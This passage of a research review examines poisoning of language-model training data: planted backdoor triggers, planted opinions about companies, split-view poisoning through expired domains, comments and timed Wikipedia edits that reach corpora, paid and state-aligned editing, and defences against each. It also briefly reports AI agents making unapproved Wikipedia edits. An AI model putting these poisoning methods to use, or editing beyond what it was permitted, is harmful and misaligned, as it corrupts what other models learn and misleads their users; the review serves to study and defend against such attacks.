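A made-up trigger appears only in the documents that the attacker planted. Suppose that k planted documents continue a phrase in the attacker's way, and that a fraction c of the N other documents in the corpus continue it in another way. If nothing else in the text tells the two groups apart, the prediction with the lowest loss gives the attacker's version a probability of:

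q = k / (k + cN)

For a made-up trigger, c is 0, so q is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. If other people write about the subject, c is above 0 and q falls as the corpus grows. The table applies the formula to 250 planted documents in a corpus of 3.15 billion documents (the number of web documents behind Dolma 3's mixture) and in one ten times larger.

| What the planted documents are about | Competing documents | Best prediction for the planted version | The same in a corpus ten times larger |
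|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An obscure subject, on one page in 10 million | 315 | 44% | 7% |
| A common subject, on one page in 100,000 | 31,500 | 0.8% | 0.08% |

A real model will not match these percentages exactly, because wording, source and plausibility also matter. An attacker can reduce the amount of competing text by writing in a form that few web pages use. Zhang and colleagues wrote their false comparisons as chatbot conversations, which are much rarer on the web than statements about the size of Texas.

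The result of Souly and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about most propaganda. A government's denial of a well-documented massacre competes with every page that describes the massacre, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of those pages. The result is more relevant to an invented scandal about an unknown person, or to a newly coined slogan, because planted text in a data void has as little competition as a made-up trigger has.

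This difference is easy to overlook. Graf and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' result as evidence that poisoning in pretraining takes surprisingly few documents, whatever the size of the model or corpus. They also use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to target with comments, although their own training experiments were about preferences between companies. Souly and colleagues say that they studied only a narrow set of backdoors and that other behaviours may need different amounts of data.

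### Does a belief shift depend on count or proportion?

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without such text did so 52% to 55% of the time.

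Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so at a given poison rate the larger models saw more planted text. Some pairs of runs therefore had roughly the same number of planted tokens but poison rates that differed by a factor of ten. The table shows how many percentage points higher each run scored than the clean model.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, higher poison rate | Larger model, lower poison rate |
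|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million weights, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million weights, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million weights, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million weights, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million weights, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million weights, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01%: +18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, cutting the rate to a tenth made little difference. At a fixed rate of 0.001%, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as many planted tokens. Both comparisons suggest that the number of planted tokens matters more than their proportion of the training data.

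But the runs with lower rates also used larger models, which may simply learn more from each example. The corpus probably also contained little competing text. The clean models hardly preferred either company, so the planted text did not have to overcome an existing preference. Graf and colleagues may have found that the number of planted examples matters for opinions the corpus barely covers, much as it does for triggers.

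Later training also weakened these preferences considerably. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the largest model's shift was only 2.3 to 3.3 points at all three poison rates. Zhang and colleagues, however, found a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion weights after later training. The two teams used different data for this training, which may be why the results differ.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) suggests that there may be no single threshold for changing a fact in a model. In the study, models continued pretraining on text containing false statements, and some facts were much harder to change than others with the same amount of exposure. A model often kept preferring the correct answer for a long time, then switched abruptly to the false one. When all the text was poisoned, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Even at poison ratios of 90%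 and 100%, the models gave the false answer only about 55% to 64% of the time.

To settle the question, researchers would have to vary three things separately: the number of planted documents, the number of competing documents on the same subject, and the size of the rest of the corpus. They would have to keep the model's size fixed, then repeat the experiment with larger models. If only the number of planted documents matters, adding competing pages should make no difference. If their share of the whole corpus matters, adding pages about football should weaken a false claim about vaccines. If their share of the text on the subject matters, only adding accurate pages about vaccines should weaken it. Researchers should test both well-known and obscure facts, and repeat the tests after realistic later training.

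The cost of an attack depends heavily on whether the number of planted articles matters or their proportion of the training data. TechSpot quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that poisoning a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. Their experiment used 2,000 articles in one-twentieth as much text, so the estimate assumes that the proportion has to stay the same. On that assumption, a corpus the size of Dolma 3 would need about 119,000 articles, but if only the number mattered, 2,000 would still be enough.

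## Can outsiders get text into a training set through ordinary web pages?

The simplest way to get false articles into a training corpus is to publish them on new websites and wait for a crawler. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), for example, reports finding pages from a network of pro-Kremlin sites in Common Crawl. Developers who notice such a site can block it, so researchers have also studied how outsiders could use pages that crawlers already visit, either by taking over an abandoned web address or by commenting on someone else's site.

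### Expired addresses

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined datasets that are just lists of web addresses. Many collections of captioned images take this form, because the pictures would take up too much space or belong to other people. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then, some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy those names and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address.

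For no more than $60 a year, an outsider could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers priced. Older datasets were generally more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010, and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, which came out in 2022. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

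The attack had been possible for years, so the researchers looked for signs that somebody had used it. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, which has 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to show advertisements. They found none in the much larger LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a sample of its domains with altered images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, still treats the attack as a practical risk and recommends that organisations check where their data comes from and whether it has changed.

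One such check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If the file changes at all, so does the hash. The maintainers publish a hash for every image, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards images with harmless changes, and many websites resize or recompress their pictures. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. Six of the datasets now come with hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, which the researchers attributed to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

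Text corpora such as Dolma 3 are less exposed to this problem because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and every developer downloads the same copy. But someone who buys a domain before the crawler's next visit can still get new text into the archive. A hash would not help, because an ordinary web page has no trusted original and its owner may rewrite it completely between visits. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control more of them, but propaganda that many outlets republish would pass that test.

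### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let strangers add text without buying anything. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left under an article would end up in a training corpus. For a page picked at random from the crawl, they multiply three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

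The result is about 0.13%, or one page in 740.

The estimate comes from a sample of Common Crawl's files from December 2025. In the sample, 372,883 pages had comment sections, and 84,429 of these let people post without creating an account. WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, supplied the comment section on 85% of the pages that had one. To confirm that comments reach the extracted text, the researchers set up their own WordPress sites and posted comments there. They posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the people who run and read them.

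Filtering removes far more comments than extraction does, but the filters accept or reject whole pages, so comments still on an accepted page get through with it. In one simulation, a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. The researchers also had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the comments' chances of getting through. This may be because whether a page passes depends mostly on the rest of its text.

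For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues had 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks in a pool of 9.97 billion, or 0.067%. The figure for comments is twice as high, at 0.13%, which suggests that ordinary pages give an attacker at least as much opportunity to insert text as Wikipedia, for which Carlini and colleagues had described an attack using timed edits. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Pages with comments would make up an even larger share of those remaining documents. But a comment is usually a few sentences on a page about something else, and many developers give Wikipedia extra weight.

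In earlier work, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. The formula implies that an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages at random to plant that many, or post about 6,300 comments if they used only pages that accept comments. But the 250 documents were nearly 30 times as long as the texts Graf and colleagues planted in their own experiments, which were roughly 60 tokens each.

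Changing a model's opinion would take many more comments. In those experiments, about 270,000 planted tokens shifted a model's preferences by around ten percentage points before fine-tuning. That is 4,500 comments of 60 tokens each, and an attacker would have to post about 114,000 to get that many into the training data. If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the corpus rather than the number of tokens, an attacker would have to post about 25 million comments to reach even the lowest poison rate tested, 0.001%, in a corpus the size of Dolma 3.

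All these figures assume that a comment appears on the page and stays there until the crawler arrives. Graf and colleagues identified comment forms from the pages' code, which does not show whether a site blocks automated posts, so they may have overestimated how many pages accept them. If sites stopped nine comments in ten, an attacker would need ten times as many attempts to place the same number.

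The survival rates also come from a single pipeline, the one behind Dolma 3. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same pages through three common extraction programs and applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. One of the programs is designed to capture comments along with the main text, while another focuses on full sentences and drops much else. A company with a different extractor could therefore keep far more or far fewer comments than Graf and colleagues estimate. The companies' own crawlers may also visit different pages from Common Crawl's.

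The risk is probably greater for languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the corpus. Developers who publish their data and filters give attackers useful information, but they also make this kind of research possible.

### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of cases, the slot was an empty placeholder, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that fetch advertisements in a visitor's browser. Advertising might otherwise be an even easier route, since an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites without their owners choosing the advertisement.

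Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers visited 10,000 of the pages again with a crawler that behaves like a full browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but the advertisement usually sat in a separate frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% of the slots added any text to the page itself. None of that text came from advertisers. Two-thirds of it was links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show, and the rest was stray code.

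This finding does not cover sponsored articles, which site owners agree to publish and extraction programs treat like any other text. The researchers left them out because buying enough of them would be difficult.

### What machine rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as Droste and colleagues did for their German model. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text would survive the rewriting. They added four kinds to pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

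| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A prompt repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, but usually without the trigger meant to produce them. Rewriting therefore works well against the attacks that have needed the fewest documents in experiments, because those attacks depend on odd strings that a paraphrase leaves out. It is much less effective against a fluent false claim, and may even improve the claim's style.

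### Does the effect last after fine-tuning?

Graf and colleagues concentrated on claims in their training experiments because claims survive rewriting best. They wrote the planted comparisons in several formats. One looked like a conversation between a user and a chatbot, with labeled speakers, and a developer could easily filter it out. Another used the same kind of question and answer without labels, so it looked more like something a reader might post.

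The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model favoured the promoted company than a clean model did. The poison rate was 0.1%, and fine-tuning used clean examples.

| Model size (weights) | Chat labels, before fine-tuning | Chat labels, after | No labels, before fine-tuning | No labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
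| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text had a similar effect at every model size and in both formats. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the shift from the labelled text remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% remained in the two largest. The effect of the more naturally worded text disappeared in the two largest models. The remaining shift from the labelled text may be partly chance, since it barely depended on the poison rate in the largest model.

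Planting comments on web pages is therefore much less alarming for finished chatbots, at least when the aim is to change which of two companies a model prefers. The comments could enter the training data and shift the base model, yet have almost no effect that users would notice. Developers who build directly on a base model, without such fine-tuning, would have less protection.

Larger models are not necessarily safer, because the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted in them did survive later training. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference from Graf and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues used only about a million tokens for each pair of products or facts, while Graf and colleagues' largest model saw about 56 million tokens on at most three pairs of companies.

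*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The researchers controlled the whole corpus, so they could add such documents far more freely than a commenter could.

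### Unwanted text that has already got in

Spammers have been adding text to other people's pages for years, and some of it has reached training corpora. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that pornography, gambling promotions and similar material made up about 2% of the Chinese text in mC4, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. One page from a news site had ordinary reporting in the middle and spam at both ends, and the name of one gambling game appeared 67 times. The researchers did not establish how the spam got there, but the spammers were presumably trying to attract gamblers and raise search rankings rather than influence language models.

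OpenAI's models show traces of the same kind of spam. A phrase gets its own token if it is common enough in the text used to build a model's vocabulary. Among GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of three or more characters, 46.6% were spam of this kind, while GPT-4 had none. Yet GPT-4o repeated these phrases correctly only 54% of the time when asked, compared with 96% for normal ones. One possible explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from spam-filled text, then filtered out much of the spam before training the model. The vocabulary is therefore good evidence that spam got into OpenAI's data, but little evidence of how the spam affected the model's answers.

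An accident produced a clearer effect. In its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described an early version of the model that sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company supposedly involved in its training. The company was fictional and came from an earlier experiment. About 150,000 publicly released transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that set out the fictional scenario. The model brought up the story mostly when a prompt copied the transcripts' unusual format or asked about animal welfare.

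Anthropic fixed most of this with extra training on the experiment's prompts, paired with answers from an older model that had not been trained on the transcripts, though a trace of the behaviour remained. Staff could make the repair because they recognised their own story. They would struggle to recognise a stranger's false claim about a company or a politician. Anthropic now puts a distinctive string of characters in the transcripts it releases so that developers can find and exclude them.

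### Closing the comment route

Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs treat comments separately from the main text, either removing them or filtering them more strictly. Removing them all would be simple but would throw away useful discussion, including readers' corrections. Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and look more closely at comments added between them. For Dolma 3, that comparison would have to happen before deduplication, which keeps only the latest version of near-identical pages.

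Website owners have their own reasons to keep out unwanted comments. They can require accounts, limit how quickly people post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive messages. The researchers' test sites accepted anonymous comments under WordPress's default settings, so changing those defaults could close many pages to such comments at once.

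## What can edits to Wikipedia do to a model?

An edit to Wikipedia can influence language models more than a comment on a news site can, because almost every developer trains on Wikipedia and many give its text extra weight. But volunteers watch for bad changes and can undo them in seconds, so an edit gets into a corpus only if it is still there when somebody copies the article. A vandal can try to make an edit just before the article is copied, and paid editors and campaigners can make changes that stay in place for years.

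### Vandalism caught in a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and publishes regular dumps, which are copies of the whole encyclopaedia. If a volunteer repairs a vandalised article after ten minutes, readers stop seeing the vandalism, but a dump that copied the article during those ten minutes will always contain it. Carlini and colleagues worked out how often an attacker could time an edit so that a dump captures it before it is repaired.

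At the time, the English edition produced a dump on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers, and the job took nearly a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published the start time, and the programs worked at about the same speed each time. An outsider could therefore predict when a program would copy article i:

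tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time the new dump starts, and the part in brackets is how long the previous dump took to reach the same article. If that took nine hours and the new dump starts at midnight, the attacker would edit the article shortly before 9 a.m.

Wikimedia does not publish when it copied each article, so the researchers estimated the time from the edit history. An article must have been copied between the last edit that appears in the dump and the first that doesn't, and neighbouring articles narrow the range further. Allowing for errors in these estimates and in the predictions, an attacker could expect to edit an article within about an hour of the copying. In 18 months of edits to the English edition, about 32% of reversions took longer than that.

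To estimate the share of malicious edits that would get into a dump, Carlini and colleagues used a strict rule:

share in the dump = average over all articles of B × (1 − R)

B is 1 if the edit is made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article, and 0 otherwise. R is the probability that a volunteer reverts the edit before the latest time the program could have copied the article. An edit made too late fails because B is 0, and one made too early will probably fail because R is high. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%.

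This is a calculation rather than a test, because the researchers made no edits. It leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on suspicious addresses, which would make it very hard to vandalise thousands of articles in a day. It also assumes that the attacker tries each article only once, although an attacker could restore an edit after a volunteer removed it.

At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 vandalised articles into a dump. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 texts were enough for a simple backdoor, but they were much longer than what most vandals write. The vandalism would also be in only one dump, so a developer who downloaded the next one would get the repaired articles.

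Smaller editions are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got shares from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The share was higher than in English for 22 of the 35, mainly because a small edition takes less time to copy and the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Multilingual training corpora also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

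The researchers proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would not know when to make an edit. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so a given piece of vandalism would be copied only about one time in ten. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each dump back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they exclude changes that nobody noticed.

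Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to Wikipedia's dumps. Developers could get similar protection on their own by comparing two dumps and leaving out any text that appears in only one, though they would lose some recent additions.

The largest companies may not depend on the public dumps. Bri and Smallbones (2026) report in *Every view on the 25th anniversary of everything*, a column in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have signed deals with Wikimedia's commercial service, as Perplexity and Mistral AI did earlier. The companies pay for easier, structured access to the same freely licensed text. If a company trains on that supply, an attacker could not use the public timetable to work out when the company copied an article.

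### Slow and covert editing

An edit that nobody reverts does not need careful timing, because every later dump will contain it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, described in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* how the firm, Portland Communications, had arranged such edits for its clients. The article cites six former employees who said that Qatar had asked the firm to change the country's page so that readers would not immediately see criticism of the state. Qatar was then facing reports about the deaths of migrant workers building stadiums for the 2022 World Cup.

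Portland had already been caught editing Wikipedia, so this time it hired a middleman. The Bureau found that the edits changed the qualifiers on negative coverage or buried it under more favourable material. Some edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau.

Small changes of this kind tend to last. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli explains that they make a story seem credible because hardly anyone notices them. But in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the editor of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism says the Bureau's investigation showed how difficult it is to make paid edits that break the rules. The editor was responding to a post, endorsed by Elon Musk, which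 claimed that the investigation had exposed Wikipedia as thoroughly corrupt.

The Bureau's evidence is about articles and doesn't show that the edits changed any model. Moving criticism further down an article hides it from the many people who read only the top. A model in pretraining processes the whole article, so the move may make little difference, but deleting or rewording the criticism would change what the model learns. The corpora also include newspaper articles, which covered the workers' deaths at length. The edits that obscured the court case are more likely to have had an effect, because fewer pages discuss that case.

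In the dispute over Estonian birthplaces, the wording is harder to call true or false. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940 and ruled it, apart from a period of German occupation, until 1991. Estonia regards Soviet rule as an illegal occupation, so Estonian editors wanted Wikipedia to give "Estonia" as the birthplace of people born in those years. Other editors preferred "Estonian SSR, Soviet Union", the name the authorities used at the time.

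One account, which signs its posts "Gigman", added the Soviet wording to nearly 600 biographies, including that of Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief. The Estonian journalist Ronald Liive called this "mass manipulation on an industrial scale". The Signpost (2026) confirmed that the account had added the wording to many biographies and had edited for more than 20 hours on several days, though it spent some of that time on other subjects.

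Accounts of how Wikipedia settled the matter differ. *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026) relays a report by *Le Monde* in which the Wikimedia Foundation said that volunteers had reached a consensus over six weeks. But The Signpost found that several formal discussions had closed with "no consensus", and that some administrators took this to mean the Soviet wording should stand. Both sides ignored a proposed compromise, "Estonia under Russian occupation".

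EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, attributes the edits to coordinated actors aligned with the Kremlin. It calls the edits LLM grooming, the practice of publishing material so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. It does not test any model and gives no evidence of who directed the edits, which one person with strong views could have made alone.

The edits might still affect a model, because the same wording in hundreds of biographies could teach it a general rule about how to describe people born in Soviet-era Estonia. The effect would probably be small for Kallas, whose birthplace appears on many other pages, and larger for a minor Estonian athlete whose only English biography is on Wikipedia. *Le Monde* dated Gigman's long editing sessions to December 2025, so a model trained on an older copy of Wikipedia cannot have picked up the wording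 from them. A chatbot that looked up the articles could repeat the wording on the day it was added.

The most serious documented case is the takeover of the Croatian Wikipedia. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) report that a small group of administrators controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They add that when other editors objected, the group undid their changes, banned them or blocked them.

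Neither of the defences proposed for dumps would have helped, because the people who would normally have corrected the articles were the ones distorting them. Every dump of the Croatian edition over nine years contained their distortions. Google's multilingual BERT, a text-analysis model released in 2018, must have learned from them, because it was trained entirely on the 104 largest editions of Wikipedia, including the Croatian one. Nobody seems to have measured whether this changed how the model treated Croatian history. The researchers studied how the edition governed itself, not what models learned from it.

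In a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation dated 27 August, the US House Oversight Committee (2025) announced an inquiry into organised attempts to influence American opinion through Wikipedia. The committee relied on two reports. In one, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, alleged coordinated anti-Israel editing. The other, by DFRLab, dealt partly with links to pro-Kremlin sites in Wikipedia articles. The committee asked for any analysis of coordination by foreign states or academic institutions, along with the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors whom Wikipedia had disciplined.

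The letter presents no new evidence about articles. It mentions chatbots only when describing DFRLab's report, as systems that train on the manipulated material. The Insider reports the ADL's finding that 30 editors had made more than 1.6 million edits to articles about Israel and Palestine in ten years, and states that distortions in Wikipedia have already affected chatbots' answers. A count of edits cannot establish that effect. It also cannot show how many of the edits were biased, because it includes spelling corrections and repaired links as well as substantive changes.

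### 125 edits about animal welfare

Brazilek and colleagues tried to measure the effect on models of 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia pages. The edits were made by volunteers who call themselves the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and they cover subjects such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The researchers tested the edits in three ways.

They began with TrackStar, a data attribution method that compares how a document and a question would each change a model's weights in training. They took 36 pairs of passages from 31 of the pages, with one passage in each pair about animal welfare and the other about something else, such as the company's history. They then put 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same organisations and people to Llama 3.1 8B. If the subject made no difference, on average half of the five highest-scoring passages for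 each question should have been about animal welfare. Animal welfare passages made up 68% of the top five for the questions about animal welfare and 52% for the general questions.

For the second test, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They used another attribution method, MAGIC, to estimate how removing each passage would change the model's predictions. They repeated the training with the passages in five different orders. Each time, the ten passages with the most influence on the model's predictions for animal-welfare questions all came from the edits. For general questions, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, about what chance would produce.

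In the third test, which needed no attribution method, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the animal-welfare passages and another on the random ones, then measured each copy's perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on animal-welfare text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
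| Fine-tuned on random Wikipedia text | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The researchers' main figure, an improvement of 32%, compares the two fine-tuned models. Compared with the original model, the improvement was 29%.

Together, the tests show that a model trained on text about animal welfare gets better at predicting such text, which is the normal effect of training. Random passages from Wikipedia would make a poor comparison for any specialised subject, and the same tests would probably give similar results for 118 passages about cricket. In the third test, according to the methods section, the researchers tested each model on the two sets of passages they had used for training, so some of the improvement may be memorisation. The abstract describes this text as "held-out", which would mean that the model had not trained on it.

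Passages from the same articles, which the first test used, are a better control because they share the article's subject and style. But they still don't separate the effect of how the volunteers present animal welfare from the effect of the topic itself. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing the edits with animal-welfare text by other people.

A more direct test would train one model on the articles from before the edits and another on the edited versions. The researchers decided against using the older versions as controls because these mention the same companies and overlap in subject, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart. But the small difference between the versions is what the volunteers contributed, and if it is hard to detect when everything else stays the same, the edits did not change much.

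The researchers measured how well models predict text. They did not ask a chatbot questions and read its answers, and they describe the link to actual conversations as important future work. The paper's example questions, some of which are just short phrases such as "Company A animal testing", come without answers. The scores therefore appear to reflect how well the model predicts the wording of a question, and a model could improve at that without becoming more critical of a company.

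The researchers argue that leading models have nevertheless already absorbed the edits, with an effect only two to five times weaker than in their tests. A leading model might train on 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 1 trillion for the small model. But if its developers gave Wikipedia three times the normal weight and trained on it three times, the edits would be diluted by a factor of only 15 / (3 × 3), or about 1.7.

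That calculation compares two pretraining runs, but the effects came from fine-tuning on a couple of hundred passages, at least half of them about animal welfare. If the 118 passages averaged 300 tokens, they would total about 35,000 tokens, or 0.0000006% of a corpus the size of Dolma 3.

The number of tokens may matter more than their share, though. If a model were trained on each passage nine times, the passages would amount to about 320,000 tokens, roughly the number that shifted models' preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments repeated a few comparisons between companies, whereas the volunteers' edits cover more than a hundred subjects, most of them mentioned once or twice. The edits could plausibly affect what a model associates with a particular restaurant chain, but a general shift in its attitude to animals is much less plausible.

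The researchers also point out that news reports and campaigners' press releases contain the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. But if a model can learn about a broken promise from twenty news stories, the Wikipedia passage adds less than it would on its own.

All three researchers disclose ties to animal-welfare organisations, and supporters of that cause have an interest in finding that the method works. One of their more useful results does not depend on whether the method works. The most influential passages consistently contained specific promises, names and dates, while ratings and brief statements of a politician's position seldom ranked near the top.

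### How well Wikipedia defends itself

Volunteers quickly revert most obvious vandalism, and AI agents have not caused much visible damage so far. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation traced unapproved edits to agents it believes OpenAI operated, but that these edits were not on pages general readers see. Reverting works much less well against a polite, sourced edit that shifts an article's emphasis, because other editors may not see anything to revert.

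Wikipedia's sourcing rules make it harder to invent facts. Editors keep a public list that rates frequently used sources, and they have blocked the worst of them. Researchers at Cornell, whose work The Signpost reviewed, found that only 0.6% of English articles cited a blocked source, though 22% cited at least one that the list rates "generally unreliable". In Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopaedia from Musk's company xAI, 5.5% of articles cited a blocked source. But the rules do little to stop an editor from misleading readers by choosing among reliable sources. The animal-welfare volunteers followed the rules while deliberately drawing attention to one side of a company's record.

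Corrections on Wikipedia also do not reach copies on other sites. The Cornell researchers found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles they collected in October 2025 carried a licence notice marking them as adapted from Wikipedia. A mistake that Wikipedia's editors later fixed could remain in the adapted version, where a crawler could collect it.

Wikipedia can also ban editors from a subject. The English edition's Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 experienced editors elected by other editors, rules on serious disputes over conduct. In a letter to the Foundation, the Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, noted that the committee had barred eight editors from articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Five of them were among the 30 whom the ADL had accused. A ban stops an editor from making further changes but leaves the old ones in place until somebody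 reviews them.

Bans and page locks protect whichever version the administrators who use them prefer. In the Estonian dispute, Liive complained that administrators had banned volunteers who tried to restore "Estonia" and had locked Kallas's article with the Soviet wording in place. The group that controlled the Croatian Wikipedia used bans to keep critics out for years.

Small editions are more exposed because they have fewer people to notice a bad edit or outvote a determined group. Christophe Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes in an essay that The Signpost republished that the Hindi edition has about 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, and the Swahili edition has 80,000 for 100 million. New registrations across Wikimedia's projects also fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Where little other text exists in a language, a distorted article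 is also more likely to fall into a data void.

An edition's vulnerability to takeover depends on its governance as well as its size. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *On The Challenges of Governing the Online Commons*, each of Wikipedia's 300 or so language editions sets most of its own rules, and the Serbian edition coped with similar threats better than the Croatian one, although the two share software and much of their language and culture. *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"* (Bri and Bayer, 2024) reports the researchers' explanation that the Croatian edition's administration was closed to newcomers and had too few rules limiting what administrators could do.

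An earlier report for the Foundation put more emphasis on how few and how alike the editors were. According to The Signpost (2021), the report concluded that this had let one administrator take control, using extra accounts and a group of followers. It recommended that Croatian editors rebuild their own system of government and ask the rest of the Wikimedia movement for oversight when needed.

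## Has state-controlled media changed what chatbots say?

A government that controls its country's newspapers can spread its version of events across the web, where it can enter training data without anyone vandalising an encyclopaedia or posting comments on other people's websites. This has probably changed what widely used chatbots say about China and several other countries. The evidence is indirect because companies do not let outsiders see their training data or retrain their models.

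*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents most of this evidence in six studies. Five concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. The researchers accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

### Official text in an open corpus

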